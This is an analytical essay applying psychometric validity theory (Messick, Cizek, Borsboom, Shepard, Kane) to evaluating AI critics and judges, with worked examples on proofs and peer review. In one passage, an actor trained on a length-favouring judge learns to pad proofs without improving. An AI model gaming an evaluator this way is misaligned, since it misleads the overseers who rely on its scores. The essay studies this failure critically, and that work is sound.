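Peer review is another source of rewards, because authors often reply to each comment on their paper. For *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) collected reviews and replies for about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4.1 labeled each comment by whether the authors agreed with it and whether they promised to act on it, by revising the paper or taking up the point in future work.

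The labels therefore separate valid comments from those that authors acted on, but the training largely combines the two signals. Mun and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on comments with both labels. They then trained it to prefer sets of comments with more successes, and to prefer good comments over versions they had deliberately made vague, inaccurate or rude. They didn't train separate critics on validity and action, so the experiment can't show what each signal contributes.

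Thirteen researchers then assessed the trained model's comments on their own papers. They agreed with 58.1% of the comments but said they would act on only 40.3%, so they agreed with some comments that they did not plan to act on. The untrained model's figures were 41.5% and 32.3%, but with only about 60 comments from each model, neither difference between the models was statistically significant. The trained model's comments did score significantly higher on specificity and helpfulness.

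Neither label shows that a comment was true or that the paper improved. Authors may accept a poor suggestion because the reviewer can influence whether the conference accepts their paper, or reject a good one because they have no time to run another experiment. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that replies are an imperfect measure of quality for reasons like these.

### Small models and known answers

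Most of the trained critics have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the actors are often as small. The benefit of training a critic may shrink as actors improve. When Xi and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter critic with a 72-billion-parameter actor on 500 MATH problems, Critique-RL raised the critic's accuracy from 80.2% to 89.2%, but the actor's score after revision rose only from 79.2% to 80.3%.

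The method also may not transfer easily to other work. Meng and colleagues adapted Critique-RL to web pages, keeping the actor fixed. Training the critic this way raised the score on WebRise from 32.8 to 33.8 but lowered it on WebGen-Bench from 31.1 to 28.5. However, they were testing Critique-RL as a rival to their own method, and Critique-RL's inventors might have adapted it better. Xi and colleagues had more success with news summaries, where a reward model scored both the original and revised versions. But they also judged the critic's accuracy by its agreement with the reward model, so any mistakes in the reward model affected both the accuracy reward and the outcome reward.

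The reliance on known answers is a more serious limit than the size of the models, because a team without labels to check a critic's verdicts against may be able to reward it only for outcomes. Critics trained that way could become as lopsided as those on GSM8K, a problem that Xi and colleagues could see only because they had such labels.

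## Messick's case for counting consequences as evidence of validity

A team with no trusted labels can still observe the consequences of using a judge. Psychometricians have long disagreed about whether such consequences are evidence of what a test's scores mean. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American exam producer, made the best-known case that they are. But he argued that whether they count depends on why they occurred.

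### From correlation to constructs

Until the 1950s, testers mostly judged a test by its correlation with a criterion, without needing a theory of what the test measured. For example, an air force might give trainee pilots a coordination test, record who later passed flight school, and treat the test as valid if high scorers passed more often.

This method is only as good as the criterion. If instructors tend to pass the trainees they like, a test of charm will predict who passes, and the air force may mistake it for a good test of flying ability. A quality such as anxiety has no single outcome that everyone would accept as a criterion.

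The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an alternative in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They treated the construct as part of a theory that predicts how scores should relate to many other things, a web of relations they called a nomological network. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores rise before an operation, fall after successful treatment, agree with nurses' observations and have little to do with vocabulary. If the predictions hold, they support both the theory and the test. If one fails, the researcher has to work out whether the theory or the test is wrong.

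Testers came to divide validity into three types: content (whether the questions cover the subject), criterion and construct. Messick attacked this division in a long chapter in 1989 and again in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). If the types are separate and interchangeable, a tester can pick whichever is easiest to show. In his unified view, all three supply evidence on the single question of whether a score means what its users think it means and justifies what they do with it.

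Messick's definition of a score is broad enough to cover the verdicts of AI judges, although he was not writing about them. It includes ratings of performances and measures of objects, such as the quality of artistic products, as well as measures of people. He divided the evidence into six aspects, and the last column shows how they apply to a judge of proofs.

| Aspect | What the tester checks | Example for a judge of proofs |
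|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Whether the tasks are relevant and cover the construct | Whether the trial proofs contain all the main kinds of error |
| **Substantive** | Whether the expected processes produce the responses | Whether the judge follows the argument or reacts to its style |
| **Structural** | Whether the scoring matches the structure of the construct | Whether one fatal gap is enough to fail a proof, however good the rest is |
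| **Generalisability** | Whether scores keep their meaning across groups, settings and tasks | Whether verdicts on geometry are as sound as verdicts on algebra |
| **External** | Whether scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | Whether scores follow experts' grades more closely than they follow length |
| **Consequential** | What follows from interpreting and using the scores | Whether mathematicians who rely on the judge publish fewer mistakes |

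Messick accepted that testers may have to give up on a criterion study, for example because the sample is small or the criterion is unreliable, and put more weight on other kinds of evidence. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to validate an AI judge without labels. But he also held that validity can't rest on any one of these supplementary kinds of evidence, so good downstream results alone would not be enough.

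### Two threats to validity

According to Messick, the two major threats to validity are construct underrepresentation, which makes a test too narrow, and construct-irrelevant variance, which makes it too broad. He thought both were present in every assessment.

Construct-irrelevant variance can make scores too low or too high. Irrelevant difficulty lowers some people's scores by making the task harder for them in ways unrelated to the construct. Irrelevant easiness raises some people's scores by giving them a clue or an advantage.

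| Threat | In a school | In an AI judge of proofs |
|---|---|---|
| **Construct underrepresentation** | A test of historical understanding asks only for dates. | The judge checks every line of algebra but never checks whether the proof covers all the cases. |
| **Irrelevant difficulty** | A science test uses dense prose, and a pupil who knows the science but reads poorly gets a low mark. | A correct proof gets a low score because it uses unusual notation. |
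| **Irrelevant easiness** | The passage in a reading test comes from a book that some of the pupils already know well. | A flawed proof gets a high score because it is laid out like a famous textbook proof. |

Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured, and Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious". Skill in explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of what American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power", which includes communication. Similarly, clear writing is irrelevant to whether a proof is correct but relevant to whether it would make a good textbook page. Nobody can say which of a judge's preferences are biases until its developer has decided what it is supposed to assess.

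Whether an irrelevant influence on a score is a problem also depends on how the score is used. Messick's example is a knowledge test that also demands a lot of reading. If the test is used only to predict performance on a task that requires both knowledge and reading, the reading demand helps the prediction. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the score as a measure of knowledge. Similarly, an AI judge that favours long answers may be good at predicting the votes of people who also like long answers, and a company could reasonably use it to forecast those votes. Accurate forecasts would not show that the judge recognises correct answers.

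### Where consequences enter

Messick organised his theory in a table with four cells. The columns separate interpreting a score from using it. The rows separate justification based on evidence about what the score means from justification based on consequences.

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance and utility |
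| **Consequences** | Construct validity, plus value implications | Construct validity, plus relevance and utility, value implications and social consequences |

The school that uses an algebra test to decide which 14-year-olds are ready for the next course illustrates all four cells. The top left cell concerns whether the marks reflect skill in algebra. The top right concerns whether the next course depends on that skill and whether the test's benefits justify its cost. The bottom left concerns the values that come with a label. Calling a pupil "not ready" suggests that the problem lies with the pupil, when it may lie with the teaching. The bottom right covers what happens once the school acts on the marks. Pupils who repeat the course might catch up or lose heart, and teachers might neglect geometry to drill algebra.

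A critic's usefulness is a form of utility, so it belongs mainly in the top right cell. Wider effects, such as mathematicians ceasing to read proofs that a judge has passed, belong in the bottom right. Messick conceded that the cells overlap, and that utility is both evidence of validity and a consequence.

Construct validity appears in all four cells of Messick's scheme, so good results add to the case for using a test but do not replace evidence about what its scores mean. Someone who cites his theory to justify trusting a judge on results alone is using the bottom right cell without the construct validity it includes.

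Messick gave several reasons for including consequences. One was that testers had been doing so informally for decades, whenever they asked how well a test did its job. Another was that consequences can test predictions from Cronbach and Meehl's network. If algebra marks indicate readiness, pupils who pass should cope with the next course. If many of them fail, something is wrong with the marks, the course or the school's theory of how they are connected. Unintended effects can be just as informative, since the theory has to account for them too. Messick also argued that labels such as "intelligence" and "creativity" already carry values, so bringing those values into validation only exposes them to debate.

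### A common error about "consequential validity"

Messick treated evidence about consequences as one of the six aspects of construct validity. He wrote that it should not be viewed "in isolation as a separate type of validity", though people often credit him with inventing such a type, called "consequential validity".

The phrase "consequential validity" spread anyway. By 1998, when Messick was still discussing the sources of the controversy in *Test Validity*, two critics, James Popham and William Mehrens, had each used the phrase in the title of a paper.

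If consequential validity were a separate type of validity, a test could have it while measuring the wrong thing. A developer could then show that a judge improves outputs and call it valid in that one respect. On Messick's view, the improvement counts only as part of a broader argument about what the judge's scores mean.

### How the consequences came about

According to Messick, judging a test by its consequences also requires considering "how the consequences came about and what determined them". An adverse effect counts against a test when it results from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. If the test accurately describes real differences, an adverse effect that follows is a problem of social policy and does not make the test invalid.

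Suppose a university uses an AI judge to screen proofs from 200 applicants, 100 writing in their first language and 100 in their second. The judge accepts 70 proofs from the first-language writers and 50 from the others, so fewer second-language writers get an interview.

One possible explanation is that the judge accepted exactly the correct proofs, and the second-language writers produced fewer of them because they had less training in mathematics. The university might still decide that its admissions policy is unfair and offer extra teaching or change the rules, but the scores mean what it thought they meant. The other explanation is that 70 proofs in each group are correct and the judge rejected 20 sound ones because of their awkward English. That would be irrelevant difficulty, which counts against the judge.

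The acceptance rates are 70% and 50% under either explanation, but an experiment could show which is right. An editor could rewrite the second-language proofs in fluent English without changing the mathematics. The number accepted should then stay at about 50 if the first explanation is right and rise to about 70 if the second is.

### Reversing the condition for good results

A judge that produces good results poses the opposite problem. Messick did count benefits as evidence. He wanted testers to check, for instance, whether assessments based on realistic tasks improved teaching as their supporters promised. But he was writing mainly about harm, and his condition concerns adverse effects. The following version is an extension of Messick, not something he wrote:

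*A benefit of using an evaluator is evidence of its validity only if the benefit arises because the evaluator responds to the construct.*

As with harm, a beneficial effect is evidence of what a score means only if that meaning helped produce the effect. A judge therefore does not become valid because its inaccurate verdicts had welcome effects, just as the admissions judge would not become invalid because its accurate verdicts had unwelcome ones.

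One of Messick's examples supports the extension. Some American employers had adjusted test scores to hire more minority applicants, in some cases by comparing each applicant only with others from the same group. Messick described this as deliberately using construct-irrelevant variance to produce a desired social result. He did not settle whether the policy was right, but he insisted that the adjustments distort what the scores originally measured, even if they benefit society, and that psychologists should keep them apart from valid assessment.

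In the lawn problem, a revision that reaches 10 supports the critic's validity if the critic faulted the rounding and the actor corrected it. If the critic instead faulted the addition, which was correct, the new answer is just as good but doesn't support the critic's claim.

Even when everyone can see a benefit, its cause matters because it affects whether the benefit will last. Suppose an actor writes 100 long proofs and 100 short ones, and 80 of the long proofs and 40 of the short ones are correct. If a judge simply accepts every long proof and rejects every short one, 80% of the proofs it accepts are correct, compared with 60% of the whole set, so the team using it sees a gain of 20 percentage points.

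The team then trains the actor on this judge's verdicts. The actor learns to pad its short proofs but gets no better at mathematics, so it now writes 200 long proofs, of which 120 are correct. The judge accepts them all, which is no better than choosing proofs at random. A judge that checked the mathematics would have accepted 120 correct proofs both before and after training. Before training, both judges did better than random selection, so a team that looked only for an improvement would have had no reason to suspect the judge that went by length.

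The condition needs careful use because a benefit often has several causes. Messick recommended comparing a proposed test with alternatives, such as training workers instead of selecting them. The equivalent for a critic is to let the actor revise without any critique. In the experiment on refinement-oriented critique optimisation, actors achieved most of the improvement this way, so only the remainder could be evidence about the critic. A placebo critique, with no relevant content, can further narrow the possible causes.

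The absence of a benefit needs the same scrutiny. If a critic describes an error accurately but the actor is too weak to fix it, the lack of improvement doesn't count against the critic's verdict. It does count against the verdict if the actor was capable of fixing the error but the critique missed it.

Showing that the evaluator responds to the construct takes evidence other than the benefit itself. Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind people's answers might be the most illuminating evidence. He also valued experiments that change something and check whether scores move as the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when they edited scientific claims, and they didn't have to measure whether the judges' verdicts led to better papers.

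Good results can be informative even when a team already knows that its judge responds to correctness, because they bear directly on relevance and utility, which have a separate place in the table. A judge may recognise errors very well and still not help a particular actor. Good results caused by the judge's ability to recognise errors would show that this ability matters for the job.

### Consequences in the testing standards

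The American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* adopted much of the unified view. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* lists the consequences of testing last among the kinds of validity evidence that the 1999 edition recognised.

The 2014 edition kept most of this. AERA's briefing slides, *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, describe the treatment of validity as "largely unchanged", with a clearer account of how consequences bear on the theory behind a test's use. The heading for consequences changed slightly, to "Evidence for Validity and Consequences of Testing", while the other four kinds of evidence are still called "evidence based on" something, such as test content.

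The rule in the 2014 edition is close to Messick's condition. Evidence about consequences is relevant to validity when someone can trace it to a source of invalidity, such as construct underrepresentation or an irrelevant component of the test. Otherwise it may still influence the decision whether to use the test. For example, a personality test might predict job performance well but offend applicants, who feel it invades their privacy. An employer could reasonably drop the test for that reason, even though its scores would still predict performance equally well.

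Messick defined validity more broadly, as a summary of both the evidence and the consequences. His overall judgment would therefore include the applicants' offense, even though it did not reveal a flaw in the scores. Under the 2014 rule, the employer weighs their reaction separately, after settling what the scores mean.

The 2014 edition also covers claims about benefits, which are relevant to AI judges. Suppose a school district tests young children and keeps those with low scores out of kindergarten. If children with higher scores do better at key kindergarten tasks, the test is a valid predictor of readiness for those tasks. The district might also claim that screening gives children the greatest benefit. This second claim needs different evidence, because the children turned away might have gained the most from kindergarten. The test's developer is responsible for providing evidence that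 the scores reflect readiness, and the district is responsible for evaluating its admissions policy.

A company that sells a proof judge might show that proofs with high scores are usually correct, but a research group that claims the judge improves its work would need evidence of its own.

One passage about human markers applies almost directly to AI judges. When people mark performances on a test, evidence of validity includes whether they actually apply the intended criteria. For example, handwriting should not affect a mark for the content of an essay. For an AI judge, the obvious counterparts to handwriting are length and formatting.

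A new edition of the *Standards* is in preparation. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues (2025), in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, report what NCME members asked for in early 2023. AI and automation drew 24 comments and validity drew 14, and some respondents wanted more emphasis on evidence about consequences. Only 69 of about 1,700 people gave usable answers, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion in the field.

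The three associations behind the Standards announced the new committee in June 2024, in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The committee was due to present major proposed changes to the chapters on validity, reliability and fairness on April 10, 2026, according to NCME's annual meeting programme, *Moving Measurement Forward* (2026). AERA and NCME also invited comments on the later chapters at another session. The committee was therefore still revising the text in spring 2026, and the treatment of consequences could still change. The 2014 edition is the latest that NCME lists.

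### The idea reaches AI measurement

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this tradition to research on the fairness of computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that many of the harms studied there come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it. For instance, software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime may learn from arrest records. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so people from heavily policed areas can get scores that are too high. Messick would have called this construct-irrelevant variance, and the resulting harm would count against the scores under his condition.

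Jacobs and Wallach listed seven aspects of construct validity, the last of which they called consequential validity. Messick resisted that name, but they followed him in treating consequences as part of construct validity. Wallach and colleagues used the same seven aspects in their 2025 position paper on evaluating generative AI models for qualities such as reasoning ability or a tendency to stereotype people.

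A list of this kind reminds developers to look at consequences, but it doesn't specify how much a good result should count. A team could record a rise in correct answers under consequences and take it as support for its judge. Under the reversed condition, the team would also have to show that the rise happened because the judge could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

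## Objections to counting consequences, and the replies

Messick's critics would not count that rise in correct answers towards the judge's validity. They agree that people who use a test should study its effects, but they object to treating the effects as evidence of what the scores mean. Their argument goes like this:

1. Validity concerns what a test's scores mean.
2. The benefits or harms of using a test do not change what its scores mean.
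3. Benefits and harms are therefore not evidence of validity.

The conclusion does not quite follow. A good result could be evidence of what a score means without changing that meaning, just as wet streets are evidence of rain without causing it. The result is evidence as long as it is more likely when the score has that meaning than when it does not. For their conclusion to hold, the critics have to show that results rarely depend on what scores mean, or that too many other things affect results for anyone to infer the meaning from them.

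### Meaning and use as separate questions

James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, called consequential validity the right concern but the wrong concept in the title of a 1997 article. In *A Misunderstood Grail*, Popham (2008) defined validity as the accuracy of what someone infers about a test-taker from a score. If a child answers 30 of 40 reading questions correctly, a teacher might infer that the child has mastered about 75% of the skills on the test.

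Popham called this a first-step inference. A second-step inference explains why the score is high or low, for example that the school taught the child well. Popham considered it little more than conjecture unless it had evidence of its own. Even a test that measures reading accurately may reveal little about the teaching if family background strongly affects the scores.

A team with an AI judge can similarly go from inferring that a proof is flawed to inferring that the proofs improved because the judge found their flaws. The second inference is about causes, and the improvement alone doesn't establish it.

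William Mehrens, also writing in 1997, used the example of the PSA test, which measures a blood protein that is often raised in men with prostate cancer. He argued that whether a high reading accurately indicates cancer is "separable from the consequences of whatever treatment may follow". Suppose two hospitals each have 100 men with high readings, and biopsies find cancer in 30 men at each. One hospital's treatment cures 25 of them and the other's cures 10. The readings were equally accurate at both hospitals, so anyone who judged the readings by the number of cures would be judging the treatments instead.

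Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, separates the question "What do these scores mean?" from the question "Should these test scores be used for X?" He calls answering the first validation and answering the second justification.

Suppose a state requires pupils to pass a biology exam to graduate, and more of them stay in school as a result. That is a reason to keep the requirement, but it isn't evidence that the exam matches the biology curriculum. And a close match wouldn't show that the state should withhold diplomas from pupils who fail. Cizek calls the two kinds of evidence "non-compensatory", because a lot of one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

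Cizek's account of justification covers costs, fairness and the alternatives to testing, as well as benefits and harms. He suggests borrowing methods from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether policies and services work. If a critic raises an actor's score from 60% to 70%, a team would still have to ask whether it could have got the same gain more cheaply. The answer would not show whether the critiques were true.

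### What causes a critique and what a critique causes

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler definition of validity than the mainstream one, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury.

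This definition leaves out the effects of using a test, because they come after the score. For a critic, the order of events is:

flaw in the answer → critique → revision → better or worse answer

A critique's validity depends on whether the flaw caused it, while its usefulness depends on its effects.

In the lawn problem, if a critic faults the correct addition in step 4, the criticism is still wrong even if the actor later succeeds. Someone could test the critic's validity without asking for a revision. They could correct the rounding in step 3 and see whether the critic stops objecting, then put a mistake into step 4 and see whether the critic finds it.

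An earlier version of the argument appears in Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, which gives two examples. A well-known intelligence test comes in a box heavy enough to injure someone, but its usefulness as a weapon has no bearing on whether it measures intelligence. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but measuring the loudness is still not measuring the lightning. Similarly, the imaginary judge that accepted every long proof was not measuring correctness, because correctness did not cause its verdicts.

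The requirement that the attribute exist also matters for AI judges. Borsboom distinguishes measuring an attribute from constructing an index. Researchers who combine salary, education and neighbourhood into a score for socioeconomic status are constructing an index, and they choose its components by convention and usefulness. The totals from the weighted rubrics that Zhang and colleagues used seem to be indexes too. On Borsboom's view, a judge could be valid for an individual item, such as whether an answer mentions a drug's side effects, but the question of validity would not apply to the total. The question does apply to a critic's claim that a particular step contains an error.

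Messick's critics disagree about what can be valid. Popham and Cizek apply the word to inferences from scores, as Messick did, while Borsboom applies it to the test. To explain why, Borsboom invented a "number test" in which people write down a number between 70 and 130. The evidence would strongly support the interpretation "these scores measure nothing", but nobody would call the test valid.

Borsboom also separates validity, a property of a test, from validation, the work of finding out whether a test has that property. This helps with the gap in the critics' argument, because results could still be evidence about whether a test is valid, even though they cannot be part of a property that depends only on what produces the score. Borsboom and his co-authors recommend the more direct method of studying how the attribute affects the scores.

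Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, objects to their simple definition because scores usually have several causes. For example, an intelligence test score may depend on both intelligence and practice with similar questions.

Suppose a judge gives a proof one point for being correct and one point for every 100 words. A correct proof of 300 words scores 4, and a wrong proof of 900 words scores 9. Correctness exists and raises the score by one point, so the judge is valid for measuring correctness under the causal definition, even though it often scores wrong proofs higher than correct ones.

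Borsboom and colleagues accept this consequence and treat bias and predictive accuracy as separate from validity. Shepard argues that this makes validity too simple, because people who hear that a test is valid expect it to be reasonably free of bias. Shepard goes too far in claiming that the definition works only if the attribute explains all the variation in scores, since Borsboom's thesis explicitly allows for other causes. But because it allows for them, the judge that favors longer answers still counts as valid.

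### What the golf-ball test concedes

Cizek accepts that the results of using a test can occasionally reveal what its scores mean. He cites an experiment, described by the industrial psychologist Robert Guion in 1980, in which men and women packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line. The line was very close to the workers. Women, whose arms were shorter on average, could work comfortably, but many men were too cramped to move quickly, and more men than women failed.

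The high failure rate among the men was evidence of a fault in the test. The experimenters wanted to measure packing speed, but arm length also affected the scores, a case of construct-irrelevant variance. Cizek points out that the scores still supported one interpretation, because the women really were faster under those conditions. The scores were misleading only as a measure of packing speed in general.

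The failure rate alone could not identify arm length as the cause, since the men might have been slower for some other reason. Moving the line would help to find the cause. Suppose 80% of the women and 50% of the men pass when the line is close, but 75% of each group pass when it is further away. The gap at the closer line is a reason to suspect the test, and its disappearance at the further line shows that the distance caused it.

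Cizek calls such cases rare, but even one is a problem for his strongest claim, that the best possible evidence about benefits or harms "says nothing about what the test scores mean". If there are exceptions, he can claim only that such evidence is usually uninformative about what the scores mean. How often that is true depends on the kind of test and how closely people look at the results.

He could reply that the men's failure rate is evidence about what the scores mean, not a consequence of using the test, because his list of such evidence includes differences in average scores between relevant groups. This reply would keep the two questions separate, but only by moving the evidence from one to the other. If an employer used the test to hire packers, the same figures would describe both a difference in scores and the number of men who lost the chance of a job.

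Cases like Guion's may be more common among AI judges. Lai and colleagues examined the rationales of the judge RRM-32B because the actor they trained with it had collapsed. As with the golf balls, a bad result prompted the search, and a separate check found a likely fault.

Good results are less likely than bad ones to prompt a search for faults in the test. If the golf-ball experimenters had tested only women, most would have passed and nobody would have noticed that arm length mattered. Guion's example therefore supports looking for faults when results are bad, but gives much less support to treating good results as proof that a test has no faults.

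### Whether one judgement can cover everything

Cizek objects that nobody has produced the single overall judgement of meaning and use that Messick wanted. He thinks nobody can, because the evidence about meaning and the evidence about use are relevant to different questions.

Borsboom's thesis describes a case in which the parts of Messick's scheme conflict. A medical training programme selects applicants from several ethnic groups by their IQ scores. It wants a test that measures intelligence without bias, predictions that identify the best future doctors, and a single pass mark for everyone. But when the spread of intelligence differs between groups, predicting job performance from an unbiased test will generally require a different formula for each group.

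The programme then has to give something up. It could set the pass mark at 115 for one group and 120 for another, which many applicants would consider unfair. It could use the same pass mark for everyone and miss some of the best candidates. Or it could choose a test for which one formula works in every group, but that test would be a biased measure of intelligence. Combining accuracy, usefulness and fairness into one total would hide this choice.

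AI developers face similar conflicts. Razin and colleagues tested a reward model that was perfectly accurate but trained actors slowly. A single grade for that model would have to weigh its accuracy against its slowness. A developer choosing a judge for best-of-N selection could ignore the slowness, but one training an actor could not.

Shepard thinks the overall judgement Cizek is looking for can be built up over time by a programme of research, but won't be found in any single publication. American researchers built one up this way for the use of IQ tests in special education. The conflict between accuracy and training speed fits Shepard's view reasonably well, since Shepard doesn't want one grade for all purposes.

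### Tests built for a purpose

Shepard defended the place of consequences in validity in 1997, alongside the articles by Popham and Mehrens, and returned to the subject in 2016. The later article starts from how people design tests. If a reading test is used to decide which children get extra help, it has to be especially precise near the pass mark. If it is used to compare school systems, its questions have to be fair to all their curricula. Shepard argues that since a test's purpose determines what a good design is, it should also determine what counts as evidence that the design worked.

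Shepard would treat GPT-5's low recovery in Landesberg's main experiment as evidence against its validity for best-of-N selection. Cizek could accept most of this without counting consequences, because the correlation within prompts already showed the scores were a poor guide to small differences in quality.

American court cases helped bring test use into the definition of validity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select people for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on black employees, and the company had no evidence that the scores related to job performance. The court held that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract", so even a perfect measure of intelligence would not have been enough on its own.

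California schools used IQ tests to place black children in special classes, on the grounds that children who scored below 75 would be better off there. In 1972, a federal court stopped the practice in *Larry P. v. Riles*. It accepted that the classes concentrated on social skills and grooming instead of academic subjects, and that wrongly placed children suffered lasting harm.

A National Research Council panel, whose leaders included Messick, went further in 1982. It argued that special education was meant to give children more effective teaching, so a test was useful for placement only if it helped match children with teaching that worked. Shepard concludes that even a good test of reading comprehension would not be valid for placement if the placements were ineffective.

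Shepard also argues that adopting a narrower meaning of "valid" now would be a "bait-and-switch", because psychologists taught courts, schools and the public to rely on the word, and most people take it to mean that a test is adequate for its purpose. With the narrower meaning, a company could call its AI judge valid because correctness has some effect on its scores, and let customers assume that the judge would improve their work. The broad meaning carries the opposite risk, since a company could show that its judge improves work and let customers assume that its verdicts are correct.

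Shepard's most effective reply uses one of Cizek's examples. Cizek treats whether the SAT, an American university entrance exam, measures "high school preparation for success in college" as a question about meaning, and whether universities should use it for admissions as a question about use. Shepard replies that success in college is part of the scores' intended meaning. If students with high scores still needed remedial writing classes, that would be evidence against the intended meaning as well as the use.

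The same reasoning applies when a developer claims that a critique will help a particular actor. If the actor improves because of the critique, the improvement directly supports that claim, but it is at best indirect evidence for a claim that step 4 contains an error. Whether a result bears on what a score means therefore depends on what somebody says the score means, and much of the dispute is easier to handle once they have written that down.

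### Writing out the argument for a use

Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, turned this into a method. Testers write out the claims that lead from a person's answers to an interpretation of the score, and from that interpretation to a decision. They then look for evidence for each claim. Kane (2013) calls this chain of claims an interpretation/use argument in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*.

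One of Kane's examples, from 1992, is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The argument for using the test depends on several assumptions:

- Students need certain algebra skills for calculus.
- The test covers those skills well.
- The remedial course teaches them.
- Students with high scores would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course as well.

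The need for the last assumption is easy to miss. Suppose two colleges use the same test, and each tries out both routes with some of its high and low scorers. These are their average marks in calculus:

| | Straight into calculus | Remedial course first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **College A, high scorers** | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| **College A, low scorers** | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| **College B, high scorers** | 80 | 90 | 10 |
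| **College B, low scorers** | 50 | 60 | 10 |

Among students who go straight into calculus, high scorers do 30 points better than low scorers at both colleges, so the test is equally good at identifying who is ready. At College A, it also identifies who will benefit from the remedial course. At College B, everyone benefits equally from the course, so the test doesn't help decide who should take it.

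Cizek could say that the scores are valid at both colleges but that only College A has justified using them for placement. Kane and Shepard could say that the argument for placement succeeds only at College A. They would use different words, but all three would want College B to reconsider.

A system that has an actor revise only the essays a judge rejects assumes that revision improves those essays more than it would improve the accepted ones. If the accepted essays would have improved just as much, the judge's verdicts don't help decide which essays to revise, even if they are correct.

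Cizek complains that a broad definition of validity asks for more evidence than anyone can collect. Shepard replies that writing out the argument shows testers which claims matter most. If they can run only one or two studies, they should test those claims and not just analyse the data they already have. Some facts about use fall outside validity, such as the price of a test or whether a school can afford the computers. But if pupils get low marks because they are not used to computers, Shepard counts that as a validity problem.

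Center for Assessment's *Face It* says, "If you claim it, you need to evaluate it." The article concerns tests that American states give several times a year, partly to help teachers adjust their lessons. A developer who claims that a test does this should find out whether its reports contain what teachers need and whether teachers can understand them. According to *Consequential Validity-Centered Measure Development* (2026), researchers who develop and evaluate tests have paid limited explicit attention to consequences, even though the field has long considered them important.

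Cizek also wants evidence for claims about use, so he has no reason to reject the rule. He would object only if someone used that evidence to support a claim about what the scores mean.

### A critic that is wrong but helpful

None of these writers discussed AI critics, but their positions can be applied to an invented case. An actor answers 100 mathematics problems and gets 60 right. Critic A reports an arithmetic error in every answer. Human checkers find that none of these errors exists, although the 40 wrong answers contain other mistakes. After reading the critiques, the actor reworks all its answers. It corrects 15 wrong answers and changes 3 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 72 right.

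Critic B reviews the same answers. It approves the 60 right ones and identifies the real mistake in each of the 40 wrong ones, but the actor is too weak to fix the mistakes, so its score stays at 60.

| | Critic A: false flaws, better answers | Critic B: real flaws, no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Popham** | The inference that an answer contains the slip is inaccurate, so it is not valid. | The inferences about the answers are accurate, so they are valid. |
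| **Mehrens** | The improvement does not settle whether the slips exist, and they do not. | The failure to fix the mistakes does not count against the diagnosis. |
| **Borsboom** | The named slips do not exist, so they cannot have caused the critiques. The critic is not valid for detecting them. | If the real mistakes caused the critiques, the critic is valid for detecting mistakes. |
| **Cizek** | The critiques do not mean what they are supposed to mean, so the improvement cannot justify using them as error reports. | The critiques have the intended meaning, but nothing yet justifies using them with this actor. |
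| **Shepard and Kane** | The argument that the critic helps by finding errors fails, although the answers did improve. | The critic is valid for finding errors but not for improving this actor's answers. |

Both sides would reject Critic A as a way to find errors. Messick's condition on how consequences arise also rules it out, because the improvement did not come from detecting the errors the critic named. The two sides differ more over Critic B, though they agree on the facts. Cizek would call the critic valid but its use unjustified, while Shepard would call it invalid for that use.

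Cizek's position on Critic A may look too strict. He considers it "professionally reckless" to use scores for any purpose when their meaning lacks support, but a team that only wants more correct answers has gained 12 of them. With Kane's method, the team could keep that gain without accepting the critic's claims, by arguing only that this actor gets more problems of this kind right after reading these critiques. That argument does not depend on whether the slips exist.

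Validating an evaluator by its consequences still requires evidence that its critiques caused the improvement. In *Consequences Validity Evidence*, Cook and Lineberry (2016) say a test's consequences can come from the act of taking it as well as from the interpretation of its scores. Similarly, receiving any objection, whatever its content, might prompt an actor to check its work.

The modest argument also applies only to this use. If a teacher used Critic A to mark the original answers, it would mark all 60 correct ones wrong, and the teacher could not defend those marks by pointing out that the actor's answers had improved.

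## Improvements that do not come from the content of the critique

Suppose 100 programs have failed their tests. A critic writes a specific critique of each one, and an actor that reads the critiques repairs 40 programs. When the actor reads only "this is wrong, try again", it repairs 34. When it gets only the task again, without the failed program, it writes 33 working programs. The content of the critiques therefore adds at most 6 or 7 working programs, depending on the comparison.

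Critic A, which reported arithmetic errors that did not exist but still left an actor with 12 more correct answers, might well score 34 on this test too. A critique can improve an answer in at least four ways without identifying a real flaw. The simplest is that the actor gets a second attempt, and if its first program fails, the next one may pass. Any objection can also prompt the actor to check its work more carefully. The critique also changes the length and layout of the prompt, which affect how models respond. Finally, a critic that has solved the problem itself may include the solution, which the actor can copy even if the rest of the critique is false.

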